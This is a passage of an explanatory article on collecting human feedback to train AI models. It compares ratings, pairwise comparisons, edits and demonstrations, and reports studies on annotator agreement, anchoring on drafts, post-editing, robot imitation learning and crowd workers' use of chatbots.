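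Because a comparison doesn't show the size of a difference, Shah and colleagues also tried to recover the actual values from five people's answers for three of the tasks. After they rescaled the answers to run from −1 to 1, the average squared error was much lower with comparisons for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat lower for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced errors only slightly, scores did about as well (0.350 against 0.358). They also show mathematically that the error shrinks at the same rate for scores and comparisons as the number of judgments grows. Which is better therefore depends on how noisy a single judgment of each kind is, not on how much data is collected. A developer can estimate that noise from a small trial with known answers.

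Evidence is mixed on whether comparisons help most with subjective questions, as researchers often suggest. In the painting study, the advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) analysed six crowdsourced tasks and found stronger statistical evidence of a difference between ratings and comparisons on the more subjective ones, but the strength of that evidence also depends on the number of answers, which varied between tasks. In the table above, the largest improvement is for city distances, which are objective, and the smallest is for taglines. Comparing may help most when people have a sense of the order but little sense of the units. Few people know what a 4 for artistic conception looks like, and many have only a vague idea of distances in miles.

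### What changes when both responses are in view

A person who rates the warm landlord letter alone may never question its total of 40 percent, but someone who also sees 44 percent in the other letter knows that at least one total is wrong. Comparing therefore changes what people notice, as well as how they record their opinion.

Psychologists have studied this effect for decades. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, distinguish joint evaluation, where people see the options together, from separate evaluation, where they see each one alone. People's preferences can reverse between the two. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) gives the example of two dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and no damage. People value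 the undamaged dictionary more when they see each one alone, but the larger one more when they see both together.

Hsee (1996) attributes such reversals to differences in how easy the attributes are to evaluate. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000. According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, the attribute that is easy to judge alone is often a quality, and the one that needs a comparison is almost always a quantity. In the landlord example, tone is easy to judge alone, while the total is easier to question when another response gives a different total.

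The rating scale isn't necessarily the cause. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, people in both conditions used the same scale to rate how likely they were to buy candy from two students, each working towards a sales goal.

| | Student closer to the goal | Student farther from the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seen separately | 5.78 | 5.33 |
| Seen together | 4.73 | 5.90 |

Reversals are not always this clear. *Choice Bracketing revisited* repeated one of Hsee's experiments, in which people evaluated two job candidates. The ratings differed by about half a standard deviation when people saw each candidate separately. When people saw both together, the difference nearly disappeared but didn't reverse.

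Another kind of reversal does depend on the type of answer people give. Given one bet with a good chance of a modest prize and another with a smaller chance of a large prize, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Making the bets easier to compare while people priced them did not reduce these reversals, according to *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*. Preferences can therefore change when people see both options together or when they give a different type of answer, and most studies of AI feedback change both at once.

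Bansal and colleagues came close to separating the effect of seeing both responses from the effect of the scale. In an additional test, annotators saw both responses but still scored each from 1 to 7. The winners matched those from ratings of single responses in only 42 percent of 500 pairs, about the same as for comparisons. Changing what annotators saw, but not the scale, produced almost as many mismatches as changing both. This fits the psychological research, though ordinary noise could also explain much of it. The annotators' explanations don't show a consistent pattern. In the abstract's example, raters rewarded a dense response while people comparing responses cared about accuracy, but in the main text's example, the people comparing liked the dense response and the raters penalised it.

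Translators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side than when they read them separately. When the same error appeared in both translations, they marked it the same way 68 percent of the time rather than 27 percent for Chinese to English, and 79 percent rather than 45 percent for English to German. About half of this improvement also appeared for pairs of translations they had never seen together. Song and colleagues suggest that seeing translations side by side may have sharpened the translators' standards in general, but other changes between 2023 and 2024 could also have contributed.

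Joint evaluation is not always better. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that it can give too much weight to differences that barely affect people's experience, and concludes that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable. Most chatbot users see only one response, so it may not matter to them that another was slightly better organised. But the tenant who sees only the 40 percent letter may send the wrong figure to the landlord, and a rater who saw the letter alone might have missed the error too.

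### Training on one channel or both

Whether people rate or compare responses can also affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. People then judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model, by rating or comparing them. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly chosen Alpaca response.

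| | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People rated the responses | +5.0 | +4.3 |
| People compared the responses | +5.3 | +11.2 |

Under each type of feedback, the model trained on that type scored higher. The gap of 0.7 points in the top row amounts to about four of the 553 test requests, far too few to support a conclusion. The gap of 5.9 points in the bottom row is about two standard errors, so it is more likely to be real. GPT-3.5 supplied all the training feedback, so the results show how people evaluate models but not the effect of training on human ratings or comparisons.

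Wang and colleagues trained reward models on human judgments and found almost no difference between ratings and comparisons. On a standard benchmark, their best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0 percent, and their best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7 percent. The comparison data included the strength of each preference, and without it the score fell to 91.5 percent. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7 percent. Ratings and comparisons may therefore contain slightly different information, although the gain is small and the combined model also had more training.

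Dsouza and Kovatchev were less optimistic about combining ratings and comparisons. They pooled the students' direct preferences with those inferred from ratings, which gave four labels per item, and Krippendorff's alpha barely changed (0.45, compared with 0.44 for comparisons alone). But alpha measures the reliability of individual labels, not of their average. By the earlier formula, an average of two labels with an alpha of 0.44 has a reliability of 0.61, and an average of four with an alpha of 0.45 has a reliability of 0.77. The real gain would be smaller because the four labels came from only two people, so their errors are probably related.

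The painting study combined the channels in a different way, using comparisons to order the paintings and ratings to place them on a scale. For each aspect and type of painting, the researchers chose three to six anchors, which were paintings that the specialists had rated very similarly at about 2, 3 or 4. They gave every painting an Elo score and updated it after each comparison, raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's. After each pass through the data, they moved the anchors 15 percent of the way back towards fixed positions, which were 400 Elo points apart for each step on the rating scale. They then converted each painting's Elo score, *q*, to the five-point scale:

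score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b)).

They chose *a* and *b* so that the anchors' scores fitted their ratings. A painting that usually beats the anchors at level 2 and usually loses to those at level 3 therefore scores between 2 and 3, even if specialists disagreed about its rating.

As a check, the researchers repeated the process with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without. The order of the paintings was nearly identical either way, so the anchors mainly fixed the scale. This check can't show that the scale is right, because both methods used the same anchors. If all five specialists were too generous to the paintings that became anchors, both sets of scores would be too high.

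## Edits: correcting a response instead of judging it

Unlike a rating or comparison, an edit changes the model's response. This makes it more informative than a score, but also gives the annotator more ways to be wrong.

### Three signals in one edit

Suppose the letter to the landlord contains this paragraph:

> My rent rose by 20 percent last year and by 20 percent this year, or 40 percent in total. I would be grateful if you would halve that, to 20 percent.

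A careful editor changes the 40 to 44 and the final 20 to 22. The developer can infer from the edit where the faults are, what should replace them, and that the new paragraph is better than the old one. Any of these inferences can be wrong while another is right.

| Edit | Finds the main fault? | Good replacement? | Better paragraph? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "40" becomes "43" | Yes | No | Slightly |
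| "be grateful" becomes "appreciate it" | No | Yes | Hardly, since the total is still wrong |
| "40" becomes "44" and nothing else changes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, since half of 44 isn't 20 |

A model trained to imitate the edited paragraph also learns from the words the editor left unchanged, including any mistakes the editor overlooked.

Translation researchers also separate these signals in post-editing, the correction of machine translations. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, describe a decision tree that labels each change by its effect, for example as a good correction, an incorrect change or a superfluous one.

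The main argument for collecting edits is that they make preferences easier to interpret. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, point out that two separately generated responses can differ in many ways and both be bad, so a choice between them may teach a model little. An edited response differs from the original only where the editor saw a problem. The argument holds only if the edit improved the response.

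### How to measure agreement between editors

Kappa needs a fixed list of items and a fixed set of labels, and edits have neither. A researcher could treat each word of the response as an item and label it "changed" or "unchanged". If two editors each changed ten words of a 200-word response, with no words in common, they would still agree on 180 words, or 90 percent. Kappa would correct for this (it would be −0.05), but it couldn't show whether two editors who changed the same word made the same correction. There is no short list of possible replacements from which to calculate chance agreement on the corrections.

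Researchers therefore measure the three signals separately. For the location of the fault, they compare the stretches of text, or spans, that two people marked:

F1 = 2 × (characters both marked) / (characters A marked + characters B marked).

Identical spans give 1 and spans with no overlap give 0. The score is sensitive to where editors start and stop marking. If one editor marks "or 40 percent in total" and another marks only "40", F1 is 2 × 2 / (22 + 2), or 0.17, even though both found the same error.

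Researchers can measure the replacement text with edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The distance between a draft and its correction shows how much the editor changed, and *Time Is Effort* (2025) lists it with keystrokes and time as a measure of editing effort. Edit distance can also show how similar two people's corrections are in wording, but not whether they agree. For example, "Or 44 percent in total" and "which together make 44 percent" are both correct but five word changes apart, while "Or 48 percent in total" is wrong but only one word change from the first.

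Researchers can test whether the new version is better by showing both versions to other people without saying which is which. Corrections that look excessive by the other measures can do well on this test. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), people who judged grammar corrections preferred rewrites in 83 percent of the relevant pairs on which they reached a consensus, although there seem to have been few such pairs.

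### Finding the fault

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark the errors in machine-translated news. The F1 overlap between two translators was only 0.31 to 0.35, with half credit where they marked the same characters but disagreed about the error's severity.

Much of this disagreement seems to come from missed errors. Some translators later reviewed their own marks without knowing whose they were. They left more than 80 percent unchanged and deleted only 10 or 11 percent, but they also added new marks equal to 30 percent of the original number for Chinese to English and 41 percent for English to German. So on their first pass they had found about 75 and 69 percent, respectively, of the errors they eventually marked. An edit is therefore better evidence that the changed words were faulty than that the unchanged words were fine.

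Existing marks can also mislead people. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in one document per language pair. Translators kept 13 percent of the false marks for Chinese to English and 25 percent for English to German. A few translators accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79 percent.

Researchers can measure the accuracy of edits directly by planting errors in the text. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) added 13 serious errors, such as a missing "no" or a wrong number, to machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Professional translators then corrected the texts, some with suspicious words highlighted. Those without highlights fixed 44 percent of the planted errors, while those with highlights fixed 60 to 63 percent. Every translator without highlights missed the same three wrong acronyms, which are easy to read past.

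The number of errors that people mark also depends on who is marking. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports an average of 0.53 errors per passage from one group of annotators, while an earlier dataset that used the same method had seven times as many. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences between the annotators.

Agreement between annotators can fall as texts improve. In *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* by Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017), two annotators had a kappa of 0.56 for the worst translation system and 0.44 for the best. Kappa tends to be lower when there are fewer errors to find, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators became less careful. Agreement also depends on how it is measured. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), Russian-to-English translations had the highest agreement of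 four language pairs on error spans (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88), but the third-highest on whole passages (kappa of 0.34).

Deciding whether a response needs an edit is easier when the correct answer is known. In *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), one annotator's judgments matched the answer key for 96.5 percent of 200 responses, with a kappa of 0.93. Agreement was just as high on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that few people could answer unaided, so the annotator may have had access to the answers.

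### Choosing what to put there

Chakrabarty and colleagues hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of AI-written fiction, travel writing and other prose. The writers highlighted any text they disliked, rewrote or deleted it, and chose one of seven categories for the problem, such as cliché or purple prose. They made 8,035 edits in total.

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. On average, about 57 percent of the text that one writer marked was also marked by another. Some of that overlap is due to chance, because two people who each mark 40 percent of a paragraph at random will overlap by about 40 percent. When the researchers also required the edits to be in the same category, the overlap fell to 23 percent.

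All three writers objected to "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché. One of them changed it to "The numbers stared back", while the other had the numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height". The third writer called it redundant and deleted it. They agreed on where the problem was but gave a model three different ways to fix it. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider this variety a strength, because it stops all the corrected prose from sounding alike.

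The replacement text may also matter more than the location of the edit. In another test, a language model rewrote either spans chosen by a writer or spans it had chosen itself. Readers gave both versions the same average rank, so using the writer's spans didn't noticeably improve the result.

Translators vary just as much. In a study by Sarti and colleagues, three Dutch translators edited the same social media posts without highlights and changed 7, 18 and 32 percent of the text. With that much variation and only three translators per language in each group, the effect of highlights is hard to judge. Highlights seemed to make Italian translators edit more than twice as much and Dutch translators about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest a cultural difference, but one or two unusually active editors could have produced the Dutch result.

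Some variation reflects what the editor knows. Minder and colleagues gave translators and language-technology researchers the same instructions for correcting French machine translations of research abstracts. On the 24 texts that both groups edited, the researchers' versions were 12 percent longer than the machine translations, while the translators' were only 1 percent longer. The project had encouraged the researchers to edit their own abstracts, so they may have added details that a translator couldn't know.

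### When editors ignore the feedback

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset for which NVIDIA had one group of people criticize responses and another correct them. Three to five people from the first group each wrote two to ten sentences about how helpful a response was, and NVIDIA again kept only the three sets of comments that agreed most. It dropped responses that most people found perfect, because there was nothing to fix, and those most found not helpful at all, because they would have needed a complete rewrite. The second group then edited each remaining response to address the comments and summarized their changes. The main set of edits covers 14,461 responses.

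Some editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. This was common in the early stages. Editors later redid these tasks, so 3,274 responses have both a "bad" edit, which ignored the comments, and a "good" edit, which followed them. About 80 percent of these responses answer general requests, and the rest answer questions about science and technology.

| | Average length (characters) | Average change | Standard deviation of the change |
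| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original response | 1,717 | | |
| Bad edit | 1,595 | −122 | 804 |
| Good edit | 1,749 | +33 | 727 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the bad edits were shorter because deleting text takes less effort than writing it. The averages clearly differ, but individual edits vary so much that length is almost useless for spotting a bad one. If the changes were normally distributed, a random bad edit would add less text (or cut more) than a random good one only about 56 percent of the time.

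When the researchers inspected a sample of the disagreements, they found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. They attribute this to incentives, since an editor who admits that a response has a serious fault then has to fix it, while a commenter can point it out without doing any more work.

That is plausible, but the commenters also had an advantage in numbers. Suppose everyone is right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. A majority of three people will be right about 90 percent of the time, and when it disagrees with a fourth person, it will be right 68 percent of the time, even if nobody is avoiding work. Pay or training may also have differed, since the two groups were based in different places. For general requests, 57 percent of commenters were in the United States and 3 percent in Mexico, compared with 40 and 44 percent of editors. Wang and colleagues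 give no counts from their inspection, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from incentives.

The dataset labels an edit good or bad by whether it followed the comments, and NVIDIA didn't check each pair with a blind comparison. An edit therefore counts as bad even if the editor was right to reject a mistaken comment.

The pairs were useful for training. A model that NVIDIA trained only to imitate edits returned the original response unchanged about 30 percent of the time, even when the comments named clear faults. Human editors keep most of a response, so a model that copies everything will predict most of the words correctly. NVIDIA then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged copies. After further training with this reward model, the editing model stopped returning responses unchanged.

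### Anchoring on the draft

Someone who edits a draft may keep sentences they would never have written. This is a form of anchoring, in which a starting point biases the final judgment towards it.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write some texts alone and edit AI drafts of others to sound like themselves. The tasks included wedding vows and apology letters. The researchers compared the texts using embeddings that capture an author's style.

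Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style by 0.55 standard deviations and away from the AI's by 0.41. The edited texts were still closer to the AI's style than to the participants' unaided writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. They also resembled other people's edited texts more than the editor's own unaided writing. Yet participants thought the edited texts represented their style as well as what they had written alone.

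The study probably exaggerates the gap, because each person wrote and edited different kinds of text. Someone's edited apology might differ from their unaided wedding vows for reasons unrelated to AI. Participants may also have cared about features of style that the embeddings don't measure. Either way, the words an editor keeps show what they were willing to accept, which may not be what they would have written themselves.

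### Whether people prefer the edited version

Developers who turn edits into comparisons assume that people prefer the edited version to the original. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this with 12 of their writers, who ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the AI original, a writer's edit and an AI edit. Three writers ranked each set without knowing which version was which, and none of them had edited or seen the paragraph before.

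Judges put the writer's edit first in 65 percent of the 600 rankings and the unedited original last in 60 percent. Chakrabarty and colleagues call the agreement among judges moderate, with a Kendall's W of 0.505. With three judges, that equals an average correlation of only 0.26 between two people's rankings.

Writers usually prefer edited prose, but any one judgment is noisy. A small improvement will often lose a blind comparison, so the 65 percent figure doesn't mean that a third of the edits did harm. A bigger limitation is that the judges had the same kind of training as the editors, and ordinary readers might like some of the phrases that professional writers remove.

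In a more recent study, Sarti and colleagues had translators count the errors in texts before and after other translators edited them. Serious errors fell in all eight groups, but minor errors rose in one Dutch group, from 95 to 104. More editing did not reliably bring more improvement. Without highlights, Italian translators changed 5 percent of the text and cut serious errors by 65 percent, while Dutch translators changed 14 percent and cut them by 38 percent. This comparison is rough because different people assessed the two languages.

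In most other tests from 2025 and 2026, an AI model edits a person's text rather than the other way around. In *LLUMI* (2026), participants preferred AI-revised versions of Reddit replies about mental health in 355 of 424 comparisons (84 percent). But they also had to say whether the revision preserved the original's content and style, so they presumably knew which version was the AI's.

Knowing the source of a text can change which version readers prefer. *LLM or Human?* (2026) had readers choose between research abstracts written by a person, written by an AI model, or edited by an AI model. When readers knew the source, 55 percent chose the edited abstract, but they showed no significant preference when they had to guess. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that raters tended to prefer AI-improved scientific texts, particularly for clarity, but preferred the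 human original in a substantial share of cases.

Wang and colleagues compared an AI model's ordinary answers with answers from a system that used NVIDIA's editing model. Annotators, who saw the answers in random order, judged the system's answer better for 16 requests, about the same for 21 and worse for 7. If better and worse were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among the 23 requests with a preference would occur about 9 percent of the time. The system also wrote several drafts and selected the best result, so any advantage may not be due to editing alone.

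These tests suggest that edits usually improve a response, but not often enough for a developer to assume that every edited version is better than the original. Blind comparisons between a sample of edited responses and their originals would show how often that assumption fails for a particular group of editors.

### Edits as a record of taste

Users also edit responses for their own purposes, such as fixing a draft email before sending it. They have a reason to get it right, and the developer doesn't have to pay them.

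These edits often reflect taste. Participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help", switched to British spelling, or added religious language to a eulogy. One added "She will forever be a part of our lives", a phrase that Chakrabarty's writers might well have cut as a cliché, though neither edit would be a mistake. A developer could use such edits to adapt a model to one user, but if it pooled edits from many users, some would cancel others out. Factual corrections are better suited to pooling, and participants reported making some in about 31 percent of the texts they edited.

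*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares ways to learn from user edits. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, which works well if the user has fixed everything that matters. But users may stop editing once a draft is good enough, so the edited text may still be far from the best response. A developer can instead treat the edit as a comparison, which assumes only that the edited version is at least as good as the original. Ordinary comparisons usually involve two model responses, but in these pairs a person has changed one of them. A model trained on them might therefore learn to recognise human wording instead of quality.

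People can edit movements as well as text. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a glass shows where the path was wrong and roughly where the arm should go. The push is a crude correction because it depends on the person's strength and grip, and moving one joint can shift the rest of the arm. It is therefore safer to infer only that the new path is better than the old one, not that it is the path the person would have chosen.

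## Demonstrations: writing or performing the answer

Someone who gives a demonstration works from the request alone, without the draft an editor would have. Every fact, omission and turn of phrase in the answer therefore comes from the annotator, and a model trained by imitation learns from all of them.

### Why two demonstrations differ

Suppose several annotators each write an answer for the tenant whose rent rose by 20 percent twice.

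| Source of the difference | What the annotator writes | Is it an error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | "40 percent", with a good letter | Yes |
| Limited skill | "44 percent", with a rambling letter that never asks for anything | Yes |
| Limited effort | "44 percent. Ask for a discount." | Yes |
| Personal style | "44 percent", with a good letter in legal language | Not usually |
| Several good answers | "44 percent", with a letter asking for a rent freeze, where someone else asks for a smaller rise | No |

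A slip in arithmetic is noise if the writer usually gets such sums right. Limited skill is a bias because it affects everything that person writes. Developers can reduce noise in ratings by averaging them, but they can't average two demonstrations, such as two letters written for the same prompt. They have to pick one, or train on both and let the model learn the mistakes in each.

Agreement also means little when a request has many good answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chatbot models, includes a demonstration in which an annotator wrote a rhyming poem to help someone remember the first ten elements. Another annotator could write an equally good poem that shares no lines with it.

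This also affects how developers measure training. The usual measure of error in fine-tuning is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's exact words. Suppose a request has eight equally good answers, and a model writes each with probability 1/8. Every answer it writes is good, but its error on the annotator's answer is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

A model can get better at answering while getting worse at predicting demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports this for InstructGPT. After the first pass through the demonstrations, further training made the model worse at predicting unseen ones, but people liked its responses more, and OpenAI used 16 passes. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on only 1,000 demonstrations and found no correlation between how well it predicted text and how good its answers were,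 so they chose which version to keep by hand.

### How to score a demonstration

Researchers can ask other people to judge demonstrations without knowing who wrote them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a volunteer project in which people ranked several human answers to the same message. OpenAI scored applicants' answers to a few sensitive requests on a scale of 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6. But these judgments are themselves ratings and comparisons, so they have the same weaknesses.

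Experts can instead count the errors in each answer. This works best where errors are easy to define, as in translation, but Riley and colleagues found that professionals overlook many errors even there.

A third option is to train a model on the demonstrations and test it. This measures what the developer ultimately cares about, but it scores a whole dataset at once, so it can't show which answers were bad. The result also depends on which requests the dataset covers. *Llama 2* reports that demonstrations from different suppliers led to markedly different model performance, but it doesn't specify whether the suppliers' writers differed in skill or answered different requests.

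### Written answers from 2022 to 2023

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 requests, most of which they had also written. OpenAI compared the model trained on these answers with two others that it had trained on about a million examples each from public collections of language tasks. People preferred the other two models' responses only 27 and 30 percent of the time. This doesn't show that the contractors wrote especially well, because the public collections contained mostly tasks with short, checkable answers, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended text.

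Many of the contractors' answers were also very short. For the requests that contractors wrote, half the answers were no more than 18 tokens (word fragments), which is about a sentence. A short answer leaves little room for personal style or for the kinds of error that could appear in an expert answer that takes two hours to write.

The model trained only on demonstrations lost 73 percent of head-to-head evaluations against the full InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also trained on the contractors' comparisons. However, the full model had more feedback of every kind, so this isn't a fair test of demonstrations against comparisons.

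The OpenAssistant project, published in April 2023, relied on more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote most of its 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers earned points for contributing, and extra points if others ranked their answers highly. This gave them a reason to make an effort, but also to write what other volunteers liked. A few people wrote a large share of the messages, so their style and interests carry more weight than you would expect with so many volunteers.

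Kilcher and colleagues trained one model only on top-ranked conversations and another on a mixture of their data and other datasets. The first did better on one of four benchmarks and the second on the other three. Because the mixture included outside data, the comparison is weak evidence about whether the rankings identified the best demonstrations for training.

The LIMA researchers took selection much further in May 2023. They wrote 200 answers themselves in a deliberately uniform tone and took most of the other 800 from websites such as Stack Exchange, where people answer each other's questions. People tended to prefer the resulting model, LIMA, to Alpaca 65B, which was trained on 52,000 answers written by an OpenAI model. They judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases.

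Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of selection separately. They trained one small model on 2,000 filtered answers from Stack Exchange and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the filtered model's responses half a point higher on a six-point scale. They describe this as the effect of quality, but besides requiring a score of at least 10 from the site's users, the filter removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters and any written in the first person. Some of the half point may therefore come from length and tone, particularly if ChatGPT tends to give long, impersonal answers higher grades.

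The LIMA paper argues that its model succeeded because a model learns almost all its knowledge from the text it is first trained on, and demonstrations mainly teach it which style and format to use. If so, a developer needs few demonstrations, and inconsistent style among them matters more than one might expect, because style is most of what the model learns from them.

### When the model writes as well as the annotator

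Meta reached a similar conclusion about quantity in July 2023. It set aside millions of examples from outside sources, collected 27,540 demonstrations of its own and then stopped. Its researchers had examined 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that the trained model's answers were often competitive with the ones people had written, so they decided to spend more of their annotation budget on comparisons.

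Successful imitation should produce answers that are "often competitive" with the annotators' own, so this finding reflects less badly on the annotators than it seems to. A model that imitated them perfectly would write answers of the same average quality, and a judge would prefer the model's answer about half the time. The finding does suggest that more demonstrations of the same standard would add little. *Llama 2* doesn't report how often the model's answer was better, so we can't tell whether the model had become better than the annotators or only as good.

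Meta's researchers also argue that individuals write very differently, that a model learns the worst answers along with the rest, and that the best annotators' writing ability sets a ceiling on the model's. The point about bad answers follows directly from how imitation works. If 5 percent of demonstrations are careless and the model reproduces the mixture exactly, 5 percent of its answers will be careless too. The ceiling is less strict. Suppose ten annotators each make mistakes on a different tenth of topics. A model that gives the most common answer on every topic could then be right more often than any of them. It couldn't learn a skill that all ten lack in this way, though it might already have that skill from its earlier training. Meta's safety demonstrations suggest something like this, since the model soon wrote more detailed safe responses than the average annotator did. (Whether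 people can judge answers that they couldn't write is a separate question, which depends on the task.)

### Human and model answers in 2025 and 2026

*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on 1,000 examples from a benchmark, using either the benchmark's own answers or answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote to the same questions. The benchmark's answers mostly came from people. The table shows results for the open model Mistral. The last two columns average its scores on five other tasks.

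| Training task | Same task, supplied answers | Same task, GPT-4o answers | Other tasks, supplied answers | Other tasks, GPT-4o answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 72.2% | 70.7% | 29.2% | 30.6% |
| Reading (SQuAD) | 74.0% | 74.8% | 31.6% | 44.7% |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 62.8% | 73.6% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 74.2% | 71.3% | 27.7% | 27.7% |

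On the task it had trained on, Mistral did better with the supplied answers in two cases and with GPT-4o's answers in the other two. The paper's summary is that supplied answers usually give better results on the same task, and model-written answers give better results on other tasks. But the advantage of model-written answers on other tasks comes largely from mathematics. After training on SQuAD's supplied answers, Mistral solved only 8 percent of school mathematics problems in one test, compared with 51 percent after training on GPT-4o's answers. Outside mathematics, the supplied answers gave the higher score in 8 of the 12 tests on other tasks.

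A likely reason is that SQuAD's supplied answers are a few words copied from a passage. A model trained on them may learn to reply briefly and skip the steps a mathematics problem needs. GPT-4o's answers would then have worked better because they were fuller, and people who wrote out their reasoning might have done just as well. In the same paper, the accuracy of model-written answers made only a marginal difference to the trained model, which again suggests that the form of the answers mattered a great deal.

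Direct comparisons of finished answers also favour models, though not overwhelmingly. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) had people compare replies to customers' online reviews. For positive reviews, they preferred a specially trained model's reply 50.0 percent of the time and the human-written one 38.7 percent, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the model's reply won 56 percent of comparisons. The model's advantage was clearer for negative reviews. However, the human replies were ordinary customer service, and their writers may have had little time for each one.

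Neither study tests the expert answers that companies were buying for about $200 each. A specialist who recommends a laboratory method may know something that isn't in any model's training text, but writing a thank-you note to a satisfied customer doesn't take that kind of knowledge. So the benefit of a human-written answer should depend on how much of the writer's knowledge is missing from the model's training text.

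### Operator skill in robot demonstrations

For robots, researchers can measure the quality of a demonstration more directly, because the robot either completes the task or fails. People usually give these demonstrations by steering the robot remotely, and imitation learning trains it to make the same movements in similar situations.

Small flaws can do a lot of damage because a task consists of many movements. If a robot has a probability ε of making a fatal mistake at each step, it completes T steps without one with probability

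(1 − ε)^T.

A model with a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step gets through 100 steps without one 37 percent of the time, and a 2 percent chance lowers that to 13 percent.

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a set of simulated tasks called robomimic to study such problems. For each of several tasks, they collected 200 demonstrations from one proficient operator and 300 from six operators (two weak, two middling and two good), who gave 50 each. They then trained robots on each dataset with two imitation methods. The basic method chose a movement from the current scene alone, while the other also used recent scenes.

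| Task | Method | Success after proficient data | Success after mixed data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving a can | Basic | 95% | 86% |
| Moving a can | With memory | 100% | 100% |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | Basic | 79% | 53% |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | With memory | 84% | 78% |

Although the mixed dataset was 50% larger, robots trained on it succeeded less often in three of the four comparisons. On the harder task, success fell by 26 points with the basic method and by 6 points with the method that had memory.

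Part of the basic method's loss may come from the variety of techniques in the six-operator data rather than from the weaker operators' lack of skill. Six people will have different techniques even if all of them are good. If one operator steers the arm to the left of an obstacle and another steers to the right, a robot that averages their movements will hit the obstacle. Memory may help because recent movements show which technique the robot has been following. Comparing one proficient operator with six equally proficient ones would test the effect of variety more cleanly.

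Expert demonstrations can also lack examples of recovering from mistakes. An expert who never drops the nut never shows how to pick it up again, which a clumsy operator may show often. A few imperfect demonstrations could therefore be useful if they include the recovery as well as the mistake.

### When annotators use a chatbot

An annotator who is paid per answer can save effort by pasting the request into a chatbot and submitting its answer. The developer then pays for a human demonstration but receives one written by a model.

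Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known early estimate of AI use by crowd workers. In June 2023, they paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract. They then trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries written by ChatGPT. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries as AI-written at a probability threshold of 50 percent, and 15 at a threshold of 98 percent, which gives the widely quoted range of 33 to 46 percent. Because the sample was so small, the 95 percent confidence intervals extend from 20 to 61 percent.

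The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is some evidence that the classifier works, but one that mislabelled 45 percent of human summaries would still get all five right about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The actual classifier's 99 percent accuracy on summaries of known origin is stronger evidence.

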